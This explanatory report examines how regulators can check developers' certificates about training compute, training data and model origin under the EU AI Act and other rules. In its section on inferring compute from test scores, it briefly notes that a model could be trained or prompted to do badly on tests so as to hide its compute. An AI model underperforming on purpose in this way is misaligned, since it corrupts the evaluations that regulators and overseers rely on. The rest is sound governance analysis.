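# Verifying developers' certificates about AI training compute, training data and model origin

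## What a developer's certificate states, and what checking it involves

Companies that build large AI models increasingly have to tell public authorities how much computation went into training a model, what data they trained it on, and where the model comes from. A certificate is a signed statement by the developer, or a body acting for it, that these facts are true. The authority that receives the certificate then has to verify it, which means finding out whether to believe it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, defines verification as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. It also states that self-reporting by developers does not remove the need for outside oversight.

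The European Union requires developers to report several of these facts, and a few other jurisdictions require less reporting. No authority appears to run a complete certificate scheme, with a standard form, a checking procedure and rules for certificates that turn out to be wrong. Most ideas about how to check a certificate therefore come from proposals, laboratory work, or older practices such as customs officers' handling of certificates of origin for imported goods.

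### Training, weights and compute

An AI model of this kind is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights, or parameters. To train a language model from scratch, a developer fills the file with random numbers, has the model predict the next word in a stretch of text, compares the prediction with the actual next word, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The developer repeats this over an enormous body of text. The finished weights determine what the model can do. Anyone with a copy can run the model or train it further, which takes far less computation than starting from random numbers.

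A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers, and a model's training compute is the total number of these operations over the whole of its training. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second without a pause, would take about eleven and a half days to reach 10^25 FLOP. They would reach 10^23 FLOP in under three hours. Developers typically use about that much to train a model with a billion parameters, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its AI guidelines.

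A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, counted in operations, above which legal duties apply. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service that does not represent the Commission's views, training compute tracks how capable a model is, a developer can estimate it before training starts, and it rises with cost, so the duties fall on the richest companies. The study adds that third parties, such as the firm that rents out the chips, can potentially check it without seeing anything secret.

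The same study acknowledges that the link between compute and capability has weakened. Newer models gain some of their ability from computation they perform while answering, or from training text that other models wrote, and developers update models so often that it is hard to tell a new model from a revised one. This also affects certificates, because if the rules don't specify which operations count, two honest developers can certify different totals for the same work. Erben and colleagues propose counting all computation that contributes directly to the released model's weights, with listed exceptions.

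### Declarations, notifications, certificates and attestations

A developer can document the same fact in several ways, which differ in who would have to lie or make a mistake for the statement to be false.

A declaration is the developer's own statement to the public or to a customer, and nobody else need have looked at the evidence. The summary of training data that developers must publish in the EU is a declaration. A notification may contain the same facts, but the law requires the developer to send it to a named authority, usually by a deadline, and a late or false one is a breach. In both cases the authority has only the developer's word.

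An independent body that issues a certificate has examined some evidence and put its own name to the conclusion. If the conclusion is wrong, the developer must have fooled that body, or the body must have been careless or complicit. How far the certificate can be trusted depends on how much the body saw, which the certificate should state. In a machine-signed attestation, or workload certificate, the chip or server that ran a computation signs a record of it with a secret key that the hardware holds. To cheat, a developer would have to extract the key, tamper with the machine, or use another machine for the part of the training it wanted to hide.

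A signature ties each of these statements to a signer but does not make it true. If the signature is cryptographic, the recipient can also detect any later change to the text. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) points to ordinary company registration, in which a company has to name an agent who will accept the papers that open a lawsuit, so a public authority knows whom to sue. A developer that signs a certificate likewise gives the authority an identifiable party who answers for the statement, provided that some law penalizes false statements. A machine's signature is weaker in this respect because a chip cannot be fined. A person still has to vouch for the hardware and for what happened outside it.

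### What developers must report today

In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) reviewed the AI rules of the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Only 22 percent of the provisions they found are in binding law, and outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

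The EU's AI Act contains the fullest set of these duties. The European Commission's *Article 52* and *Article 53* give the legal wording, in an online edition of the Act that includes the amendments of July 2026. Prighter's *Annex XI* reproduces the Act's list of what a developer's technical documentation must contain. The United States had one federal duty of this kind, under Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, but President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025).

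| Rule | What the developer has to state, and to whom | Standing in late 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | To the Commission, within two weeks: that a model meets the systemic-risk condition (presumed above 10^25 FLOP) or will meet it, with the information that demonstrates this | In force | European Commission |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XI | To the AI Office, on request: compute, training time, energy use, and the type, provenance and selection of the data | In force; open-source models without systemic risk are exempt | European Commission; Prighter |
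| EU AI Act, Article 53 | To the public: a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content | In force, open-source models included | European Commission |
| US Executive Order 14110 | To the federal government: training above 10^26 FLOP; for models with dual-use capabilities also security measures, ownership of the weights and test results | Revoked | McKernon and colleagues; White House |
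| California, Senate Bill 53 | Duties about "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", for models above 10^26 operations | State law, enacted in 2025 | Schwab and colleagues |
| China, algorithm registry | To the registry, within ten days of publication: the provider's name, the field of use and a self-assessment | As it stood in 2024 | McKernon and colleagues |

These are all duties to state or report facts. None requires an outside body to confirm the compute figure or the list of data before a model goes on sale, and none produces a document that another country has promised to accept.

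The European Commission's *Article 51* sets out the EU's presumption that a general-purpose model (one that can perform a wide range of tasks) has "high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. These capabilities put it in the class of models with systemic risk, which brings heavier duties. The developer can argue in its notification that its model is an exception, but the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission may also place a model in the class on its own initiative, even if its training compute is below the threshold.

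It does have one large practical effect, though, because developers calculate their own totals, and those who get a result below the threshold have no duty to notify on that ground. An authority hears at once from companies that say they crossed the threshold. If a company says it fell short, its figure is recorded only in technical documentation, which the AI Office, the Commission's AI unit, sees only if it asks. A company that openly releases a model without systemic risk doesn't have to write that documentation at all.

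A notification must include both the estimated compute and the method of calculation, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Article 53 also empowers the Commission to lay down measurement methods so that documentation becomes "comparable and verifiable". This matters because a figure that nobody can recalculate is hard to check, even if the developer calculated it honestly.

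Developers have had to provide these statements since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). For models already on the market in August 2025, the deadline is August 2027. The AI Office can now request documentation, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Office sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August 2026, including a batch to more than 30 companies that had not published their training summaries. Checking whether published statements are true is harder, and there is little public sign so far that the Office is doing it.

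The United States has moved the other way, and no federal duty to report training compute seems to remain. The 2023 order directed the Department of Commerce to establish the reporting requirements, according to *The White House Sets Forth Vision for AI Procurement and Deployment* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Covington. No existing model met the 10^26 mark when McKernon and colleagues wrote in September 2024, so the duty had hardly begun to apply when it ended. Digital Policy Alert's *Executive order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a tracker of technology policy, lists the reporting requirements among the provisions that ended with the order. In a later order, printed in the Federal Register (2025), the president told his advisers to identify actions taken under the 2023 order, so that agencies could suspend, revise or rescind those that conflicted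 with the new policy. The June 2026 order on advanced models set up a voluntary framework for testing before release, and Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) quotes a clause stating that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

### Model registries

Some governments keep, or could keep, developers' statements in a model registry, a central database with standard information about each AI model. McKernon and colleagues propose national registries for the most capable models. Developers would register a model before releasing it and provide details including its compute, the hardware, and the amount, type and provenance of the training data. Twice a year they would confirm or correct the entry. To enforce this, governments would fine developers that don't comply a percentage of their turnover and require business users to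 check that a model is registered before using it.

Existing registries hold much less information. New York City's, which dates from 2019, covers algorithmic tools that the city's agencies use. McKernon and colleagues describe the EU's database for high-risk systems as mainly a list of contacts. China's registry collects the basic details in the table, largely so that the authorities can manage how AI-generated content affects public opinion. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but outsiders can learn little from it beyond which models are in that class.

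A registry entry shows someone holding a certificate whether the developer made the statement and when, but not whether the statement is true. McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that developers have reasons to avoid reporting and that a registry may not be accurate unless developers who fail to comply face consequences.

### One certificate and three questions

Suppose a developer, D, in country A certifies that it trained its model M with 9×10^24 FLOP, used only the datasets on an attached list, and trained M from scratch in A. D wants to sell M in country B. The authority in B that must decide whether to accept the certificate is the relying authority. If a public body in A has registered or endorsed the certificate, that body is the issuing authority.

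If B uses the EU's threshold, the certified compute figure is just under it. If the true total is more than a ninth higher than the certified one, M is over the threshold and D has considerably more obligations than it has acknowledged. The ten thousand hypothetical chips above would perform the missing 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours. That is a small part of a training run, and D could easily leave it out, by accident or deliberately.

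B has three questions to answer, and a good answer to one of them does not settle the others.

A certificate is authentic if D, or the authority in A, issued it and nobody has altered it since. It is accurate if its contents are true, for instance if the runs that D lists do add up to 9×10^24. It is complete if it leaves out nothing it should contain, such as another training run or a dataset that D would prefer not to discuss. A certificate can meet one of these conditions and fail another. For example, a genuine certificate can contain a false number, an unauthorised copy can be accurate, and a list of datasets can be correct in every entry but omit one that would have raised concerns.

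EU law already separates two of these. A company that answers a binding request from the AI Office risks a fine if its information is "incorrect, incomplete or misleading", according to Mondaq. Authenticity is rarely in question there, because the company replies to the office directly. It becomes a problem when a document is passed on, as D's is, to an official who has never dealt with the signer.

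Completeness is the hardest of the three to check, and D's certificate depends heavily on it. "Only the listed datasets" means that there were no others, and "from scratch" means that M did not begin as somebody else's model. Both are denials. B can test a positive statement by examining the records D hands over, but to test a denial it needs evidence about things D has not mentioned. Erben and colleagues likewise separate checking a declared amount of compute from checking that no training run has gone undeclared. One way to check a declared amount is to calculate it by two methods and compare the results. To find undeclared runs, they suggest whistleblower protection and monitoring of large computing clusters, which can provide evidence from outside D's own files. The UN board's brief covers a similar range of methods, including human-led audits, software records that are hard to falsify,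 hardware attestation, and protection for employees who speak up.

The facts in the certificate are related, so the checker can test them for consistency. Suppose D started from weights that another company had trained. Then the statement about origin is false, and the compute figure may be too, because the counting rule that Erben and colleagues recommend would arguably include the compute used to train those weights. Under the Commission's guidelines, which are not legally binding but which it will follow in enforcement, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider with duties of its own only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If a second company trained M further, the threshold would be 3×10^24 FLOP. Data and compute also constrain each other, because every pass through a dataset requires operations. If the datasets D lists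 contain far too little text to account for 9×10^24 FLOP, B has reason to ask what else M was trained on. If they contain far too much, the compute figure is in doubt.

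## Checking a declared amount of training compute

D's certificate gives the training compute of M as 9×10^24 FLOP, but the authority in B cannot determine that number from the finished model. The weights file is the same size whether D trained the model for a week or a year. The authority has to calculate the total from training records. Developers use two formulas for this, each based on different records.

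### The two formulas

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out both. The hardware-based formula starts from the machines:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, and L is how long they ran, in seconds. H is each chip's peak speed, the theoretical maximum number of operations per second that the manufacturer lists. U is utilisation, the average share of that peak the chips achieved. It is always well below 100 percent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for an earlier step to finish. Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60 percent as the usual range for language models.

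The parameter-based formula starts from the model and its text:

C ≈ 6 × P × T

Training compute is about 6PT operations, where P is the number of parameters and T is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model processes in training. To predict the next token, the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds up the results, which takes two operations per parameter. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six. A token counts each time the model processes it. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer trained a model on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so T is about 10 trillion.

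Suppose D trained M on 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, for 30 days (2.59×10^6 seconds) at 35 percent utilisation. Suppose also that M has 100 billion parameters and processed 15 trillion tokens. Then:

- Hardware: 10^4 × (2.59×10^6) × 10^15 × 0.35 ≈ 9.1×10^24 FLOP
- Parameters: 6 × 10^11 × (1.5×10^13) = 9.0×10^24 FLOP

The two results match the certificate and each other.

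The factor of six is an approximation for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so P should count only those. The formula also leaves out some operations whose number grows with the length of the text passages, but this rarely matters much. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8×10^25 from the simple formula and 4.06×10^25 from a detailed count, a difference of about 6 percent.

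The hardware formula gives the wrong total if the developer uses the wrong peak speed, which depends on how precisely the chip stores its numbers. A chip typically handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, and the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the precision. A developer that trained in 8-bit but used the 16-bit peak would therefore report about half the true total.

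The other pitfall is utilisation. At full speed, M's cluster would perform 2.6×10^25 operations in 30 days, so 35 percent utilisation puts M under the EU's threshold of 10^25 and 39 percent puts it over. B has less outside evidence for utilisation than for any other term.

| Term | What could confirm it, apart from D's word |
|---|---|
| Number of chips | The cloud provider's invoices, or the chip seller's records |
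| Running time | Invoices, or an electricity meter |
| Peak speed | The manufacturer's data sheet, once B knows the number format |
| Utilisation | Very little outside D's own training logs |
| Parameters | The weights themselves, if B may inspect them |
| Tokens | Records of the training data, if B can match them to the run |

Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware formula for regulation, partly because chip counts and running times are less commercially sensitive than a model's design. But the formula can't separate different kinds of computation that ran on the same chips, which is a problem if the law counts only some operations.

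### What the total has to include

Neither formula specifies which work a developer should count. Recital 111 of the AI Act lists pre-training (the long first run on a large body of text), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as work that counts. The European Commission's guidelines turn this into a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including any that directly changes the weights.

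The total has to include post-training, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason through problems. Post-training used to take little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning, a common form of it, took about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training for Llama 3 405B. They estimate that post-training took about 20 percent of the compute budget for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason at length.

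Any compute D later uses on M counts toward the same total, because the Commission treats a model as one model from the start of its large pre-training run onwards, including after release. A developer whose first estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking its compute for as long as it works on the model, and must notify the Commission if the total crosses the threshold. An accurate compute certificate can therefore become outdated, so it needs a date and a list of the runs it covers.

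Honest developers can most easily make mistakes when counting compute for synthetic data, meaning training material that a model wrote. If the data is not public, the developer must count the operations used to generate it, including those for samples it discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the operations for all 100.

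The parameter formula misses most of this compute if the developer counts only the tokens it trained on. Suppose the 100 samples are equally long and the model that generates them is the same size as the model trained on the 10 that are kept. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes six, so generating the samples takes 200 units of compute and training on the 10 takes 60. Multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens trained on counts only 60 of the 260 units.

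In M's case this can determine the legal outcome. Suppose that after the 30-day run, D used 3×10^24 FLOP on post-training of this kind, with M writing its own examples and D keeping one in ten. M would then have learned from about 1.2 trillion tokens, and the parameter formula would count only 7×10^23 FLOP for them. D would add that to 9×10^24 and in good faith certify a total of 9.7×10^24, which is under the threshold, when the true total was 1.2×10^25.

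Distillation trains one model to imitate the outputs of another, usually larger, model, called the parent. The Commission does not require a developer to count the compute that trained the parent. Under the general rule, the operations the parent uses to generate material for the new model probably count, at least while the developer keeps that material private. D could still truthfully certify 9×10^24 FLOP even if M learned much of what it can do from a parent trained with 10^26 FLOP.

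The Commission also leaves out compute spent on safety tests and other evaluations, research experiments whose only result was what the staff learned, training auxiliary models that score another model's answers, and generating publicly available synthetic data. These exclusions are reasonable, but they make checking harder because a cluster's records cover all of this work. The certified figure will normally be lower than the cluster's total, and B has to decide whether each run that D subtracted belongs on the excluded list. B may not be able to tell from the chips and dates alone, because an exploratory experiment and a post-training run can use the same chips in the same week.

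Erben and colleagues, by contrast, would leave most synthetic data generation out of the total. They argue that such data can be reused, like a dataset a company might buy, and that nobody can reliably tell from a dataset which model wrote it. They would count generation only when the data depends on the current state of the model in training. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4×10^13 FLOP to produce each move and 10^11 to learn from it, so almost all the computation was generation. They also propose that, unless the authority asks, developers need not track small items in detail if together these come to less than 20 percent of the total. If D tracked 9×10^24 FLOP, it could leave almost 2.25×10^24 more untracked, which would take M over the threshold.

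The study was one of the technical inputs to the EU's work, but the Commission's version applies to models on the EU market. A certificate should name the rule it follows.

The guidelines also allow for error. A developer may use any method that, in its best judgement, gives an estimate accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure, but it must document its assumptions and uncertainties. For a reported 9×10^24, that margin runs from 6.3×10^24 to 1.17×10^25. Any reported figure above about 7.7×10^24 is compatible with a true total over the threshold, so a developer in that range can follow the guidance and still have a model that ought to be in the heavier class. The margin covers uncertainty in estimating, not a run that D knew about and left out. The missing 3×10^24 would also exceed the margin, since it is a third of D's figure.

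### Comparing the estimates with each other

Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both estimates, so that the authority can compare them. The Commission's guidelines let a developer choose one method, so the AI Office would have to request the inputs for the other method or work out the second estimate itself.

For 23 models whose developers had published enough detail, the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. Earlier research cited in the study found differences of up to a factor of 2. The study proposes treating a gap of more than a factor of 10, or a mismatch with the developer's other disclosures, as evidence of non-compliance. To check further, the authority could ask for a fuller justification and the numbers behind each formula.

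A factor of 2 between the two estimates is ordinary, but it can put them on opposite sides of the threshold. Suppose M's hardware estimate were 1.44×10^25 and its parameter estimate 7.2×10^24. The gap would not be suspicious, but only the first figure would make M a model with presumed systemic risk. The study would average the two. Its main text recommends the geometric mean (the square root of their product), which gives 1.02×10^25, but its annex recommends the harmonic mean, which gives 9.6×10^24, so M's legal class would depend on which recommendation the authority followed.

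Erben and colleagues defend a tolerant approach by pointing out that compute thresholds work on a scale of factors of ten. That is fair if the purpose is to pick out the very largest models, and most certificates will be far from the threshold. But it does not help much with M. Estimates of 9×10^24 and 8×10^25 would also pass a test that allows a tenfold gap, although the first is below the 10^25 threshold and the second is eight times the threshold. An authority would do better to require measured logs, rather than an estimate, from any developer whose figure falls within a factor of 2 of the threshold.

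The omitted post-training run is harder to detect. If D leaves the 3×10^24 out of both calculations, the two estimates still agree closely, at 9.1 and 9.0×10^24, because both correctly estimate the declared run rather than the total training compute.

Suppose instead that D's hardware figure covers everything the cluster did, which the study regards as one of the strengths of that method, and only the parameter figure leaves the run out. B would then see 1.2×10^25 against 9×10^24, a ratio of 1.33, which is smaller than the average gap between honest estimates. Recomputation could also produce this ratio. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later, and the Commission excludes this recomputation from the total. A developer that recomputed all of them would add about two operations to every six, raising the hardware count by about a third. B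 could not tell from the two numbers whether D had recomputed results or left out a run.

The two estimates can also agree because both depend on the same token count. Engineers commonly measure utilisation by dividing the tokens a cluster processed each second by its theoretical maximum. If D calculated U this way, the hardware formula already includes D's token count, and the estimates will agree whether or not that count is true. The comparison is a real test only if U comes from another source, such as the chips' own activity counters.

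The comparison also doesn't catch a developer that is prepared to lie. Suppose D really trained M for 50 days on 25 trillion tokens, which is 1.5×10^25 FLOP by either formula. It could write 30 days and 15 trillion tokens in its records, and both formulas would give 9×10^24 FLOP. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that their method would not detect fraudulent reporting, because every input comes from the developer. To check the inputs directly, the authority or a third party it trusts would need access to the hardware. The comparison can catch careless mistakes, such as the wrong number format, a wrongly counted mixture-of-experts model or a forgotten training phase that shows up in one set of records. It is still worth doing, because it takes the authority little effort and honest mistakes are probably common.

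### Evidence the developer doesn't write

To catch a false input, B needs a record that someone else made. The study considers three kinds.

Energy records provide the simplest check. If B knows how much electricity the training used, it can infer how many chip-hours that electricity could have powered and compare the result with D's hardware figure. Suppose each chip, with its share of cooling and networking, draws 1.4 kilowatts. M's declared run would use about 10 gigawatt-hours. The omitted run would take the same cluster about ten days and use another 3.3 gigawatt-hours. An electricity meter would record that extra consumption, but it would not show what the chips were doing, and serving customers also uses power.

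Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, think that such coarse energy data may reveal only large violations and that converting it reliably into FLOP needs more research. Economists have used the same kind of check on China's official growth figures, comparing them with energy consumption, and suggested that they were too high. The AI Act's documentation rules ask for energy consumption but accept an estimate. If D estimated the energy from its chip count and running time, the figure adds nothing to the hardware formula, and B should ask for the utility's readings instead.

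Cloud providers hold better evidence. Most developers that rent chips rent them from a few large companies, which record each customer's usage for billing and performance monitoring. Erben and colleagues say an authority could learn both the type of work and the amount of compute from these records. Tens of thousands of chips, joined by a very fast network and running for weeks, suggest a large training run. The provider can calculate the amount of compute from the peak speed of the rented chips, the rental time and an assumed utilisation, or more precisely from data such as the traffic between chips.

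Either calculation gives an upper limit on the customer's training compute, not a measurement of one run. Suppose the invoices show that D rented its 10,000 chips for 60 days. At 35 percent utilisation, that allows 1.8×10^25 FLOP, twice the certified figure. D will say that it spent the other 30 days running the model for customers and on experiments. That may well be true, but the hidden run needs only ten of those days. B can't conclude from the invoices that the certificate is wrong, but it can now ask D to account for a specific period and compare the explanation with other records.

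Data about the type of work might not help much with this run, either. In the version of post-training described above, about three quarters of the operations go into generating text, which is much the same work for a chip whether the text is for training or for customers. A classifier that looks for long, tightly connected training jobs could easily mistake most of the run for ordinary use by customers.

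A developer can also get around cloud records more simply, by splitting its work between several providers. Some developers belong to the same company as their cloud provider, which makes the provider's evidence less independent. Erben and colleagues find it unclear whether the AI Act gives the EU authority to demand such data from cloud companies, and about 75 percent of data centres are outside Europe, where the EU would have to rely on foreign authorities. They suggest starting with a voluntary version, in which a developer asks its cloud provider for the records and submits them as proof. That would help D if its certificate is true, since an invoice for exactly 30 days is stronger evidence than anything D could write itself. But the invoice would not show utilisation, and at 39 percent utilisation M is above the threshold.

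The remaining method estimates compute from the model's performance. Researchers have found that models pre-trained with more compute are better at predicting text they have not seen before, and that the improvement follows a fairly smooth curve. Prediction quality in turn gives a rough forecast of scores on standard tests. B could therefore test M, use the scores to estimate its prediction quality, and then estimate the compute typical for that quality. B would need nothing from D except access to the model.

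But the curve describes typical models, and developers compete by beating it. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 45 to 68 percent after extra training that took about 2 percent of the original compute. An honest developer with good data or a clever method will therefore seem to have understated its compute. So will one that used distillation, because the model gets abilities from a parent whose compute the developer doesn't have to count. A developer can also hide compute by training or prompting a model to do badly on the tests.

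The study recommends using performance to pick out unusual cases for further investigation, and suggests spot checks on models that developers report as clearly below the threshold. This seems the right use of performance. If a company certifies 10^23 FLOP for a model that performs like those trained with 10^25, the discrepancy should be investigated. But performance cannot distinguish 9×10^24 FLOP from 1.2×10^25, because one good idea about training data could easily outweigh that difference.

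### Looking for runs that nobody declared

In the checks so far, B has had a certificate to test. If a developer trains a model and files nothing, B has no figure to compare, and the omitted post-training run is the same problem on a smaller scale. B then has to start with the computers and find out who has been using them.

Erben and colleagues describe a proposed scheme in which cloud providers would identify every customer with access to more than a set amount of compute, much as banks must identify their customers under the rules against money laundering. Providers might also record the customer's corporate structure, its real owners and the purpose of the work. The authority could consult this information when it had suspicions, or require providers to report certain cases. The revoked Executive Order 14110 included a basic version, which required US cloud companies to identify foreign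 persons training highly capable models on their machines and to report the training to the Secretary of Commerce.

Providers' registers would be useful to B if they contained a name it didn't expect. If D's certificate lists one cloud provider, and another provider's register shows that a subsidiary of D had several thousand chips for part of the spring, B knows where to look. B also needs information about ownership, because the subsidiary may not carry D's name. But a reporting threshold set for whole training runs would miss a run divided among several providers. D's omitted run takes about 2.4 million chip-hours. Divided equally among four providers, it would need only 2,500 chips at each for ten days.

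Identification also covers only rented computers. The equivalent for developers that own their chips is a register listing the size, location and owner of each large cluster. A regulator could begin with public announcements, since some companies advertise their purchases. Meta, for instance, announced that it was acquiring 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The regulator could then require owners to report clusters above a certain size, and chip sellers to report large sales.

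Executive Order 14110 set the reporting line for clusters at a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations a second, which is 100,000 chips like D's. D's cluster is a tenth of that size and would not have had to be reported, yet it can reach 10^25 FLOP in 33 days at 35 percent utilisation. Over 90 days, about 3,700 chips would be enough. The American line was reasonable for its purpose, since it accompanied a duty to report models above 10^26 FLOP, but a register meant to support the EU's threshold would have to go far lower and include many more companies.

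Wasil and colleagues discuss how a government could monitor owners who do not report, mostly with treaties between states in mind. Satellites can detect data centres' cooling equipment and heat, customs records can show a surge in chip imports, and banks can flag large payments for specialised hardware. An owner can evade satellites by building underground or pumping the heat into a large body of water, customs checks by using older or locally made chips, and bank checks by buying through shell companies. Erben and colleagues consider this kind of monitoring intrusive and would reserve it for high-risk actors suspected of persistent fraud.

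In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue for tracking chips rather than buildings. Chips come from a narrow supply chain that governments can watch, while secret data centres may be hard to find. Developers are also learning to train one model across several sites, so groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could together carry out a large training run. If that becomes routine, a register of large clusters will gradually become less useful, because no single site would have to be large.

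A register shows who could have trained a model above the threshold. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to show that a particular owner did not, which they call "compute accounting". A data centre records what its chips did, lets others check the records, and then demonstrates that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. If D owns its 10,000 chips and runs them all year, it has about 88 million chip-hours to explain. M is 10^24 FLOP short of the threshold, which is about 800,000 chip-hours at 35 percent utilisation, or less than 1 percent of that total. D would therefore have to account for more than 99 percent of its chip-hours before B could rule out a crossing this way. Handwritten logs are unlikely to be that good, which is one reason for the interest in chips that sign their own records. Until such chips exist, B might learn about the missing ten days sooner from an employee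 who speaks up, or from an order to produce the cluster's job schedule.

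## Checking claims about training data

D also certifies that it trained M only on the datasets in an attached list. Suppose D left one collection of 200,000 books off that list. At about 100,000 tokens a book, the collection contains 20 billion tokens, or 0.13 percent of the 15 trillion M processed in its main run. Training on it once took about 1.2×10^22 FLOP. B can't detect an omission that small by comparing the data list with the compute total, so it needs evidence about the data itself.

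### Three claims about data

A developer can claim that it used a particular dataset, that it used only the listed datasets, or that it obtained the data lawfully. Each claim needs different evidence.

The easiest claim to show is that D used a particular dataset. D gives B the files and the log of the training run that read them, and one reliable record of this use is enough.

Showing that D used only the listed datasets is much harder, because the evidence has to rule out any other data. It must therefore cover everything that went into the run, and a single gap in the records leaves the question open.

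To check whether D obtained the data lawfully, B needs the licences, the terms that applied when D collected the data, and a legal opinion, which may differ between countries. The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), written for the EU's Court of Justice, discusses whether EU law can protect rightsholders against training outside the EU.

The claims that D's list is complete and that its data is lawful are independent. D's certificate would be false even if D had bought a licence for every missing book, because the list would still omit them. A complete list could also include unlawful data, such as a pirated collection.

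### What developers must disclose

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form that developers must fill in for the EU. The form covers data from every stage of training, but not material that a chatbot looks up while answering a question. The detail required depends on how the developer got the data, so the missing books could appear in D's summary in five ways.

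| How D obtained the books | What D must put in the public summary |
|---|---|
| Downloaded a free, ready-made collection | Its name and a link, if it exceeds 3 percent of the public text data D used; otherwise a general description |
| Licensed them from the rightsholders | That D has such licences, and that they cover text |
| Got a private collection from another third party | Its name, if already publicly known; otherwise a general description |
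| Copied them from websites with its own crawler | The sites' names, if they are in the top 10 percent of domains by amount of content |
| Scanned printed books | A description in D's own words |

D would have to name a free collection of 20 billion tokens only if all of D's public text datasets came to less than about 670 billion tokens, and for a model of M's size they would probably come to more. A website that supplied 200,000 books would be much more likely to make the list. The Commission requires little detail about licensed data because the rightsholders are parties to the contracts and already know about them. That is a good reason for rightsholders, but B is not a party to the contracts.

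The summary doesn't help much with checking compute either. For text, a developer ticks one of three boxes: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The middle range spans a factor of ten thousand, and only the top box gives B a useful minimum for compute. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens once takes at least 6×10^24 FLOP, so B could question a developer that ticked this box for a model of that size and certified much less compute.

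The AI Office may verify that a developer has filled in the form correctly, and it can impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission's notice rules out checking work by work whether a developer used specific content, and it leaves the lawfulness of the data to copyright and data protection law. The Office could therefore fine D for an incorrect form, but it does not plan to search D's training data for the books. The notice recommends that developers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped a particular website, but this is voluntary.

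A rightsholder who suspects a developer of training on its work may have to go to court with little evidence. Like Company, a Hungarian company, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot's use of news articles. Advocate General Szpunar concluded that nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained the Gemini models on the articles, and he considered the questions about training hypothetical. He accepted, however, that the chatbot had presumably used the articles to answer users. A chatbot can fetch an article from the web and repeat it without having been trained on it, so an answer that repeats a text is weak evidence of training unless the tester has switched off web access.

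Many developers have been slow to publish summaries of their training data. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January 2026 and found four, plus a similar document from Microsoft. They found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They graded the five documents on 242 points, such as whether each field was complete and clear. The Swiss model family Apertus scored highest, with 93 percent for transparency, and Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 33 percent. These grades measure how well the developers filled in the form. The graders did not compare the documents with the training data, so a well-written summary that omitted books used in training would have scored highly.

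Accounts of the AI Office's August 2026 requests for missing summaries differ. Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies received the batch about summaries and copyright alone, while Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports more than 30 for copyright and safety together. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, five days earlier than Mondaq does, and gives their title as "Simple request for information". The title could matter because, according to Mondaq, companies don't have to answer simple requests about AI systems. But Mondaq also describes the requests to model developers as legally binding.

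The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) is broader in that it sets no minimum dataset size, so D should arguably document the books however it got them. The law applies to generative AI systems released to Californians since January 2022, with exceptions for some security, aviation and defence systems. Since 1 January 2026, developers have had to post documentation of their training data on their websites. It must give the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, and when the developers collected the data. It must also state whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information, whether the developers bought or licensed it, and whether they used synthetic data.

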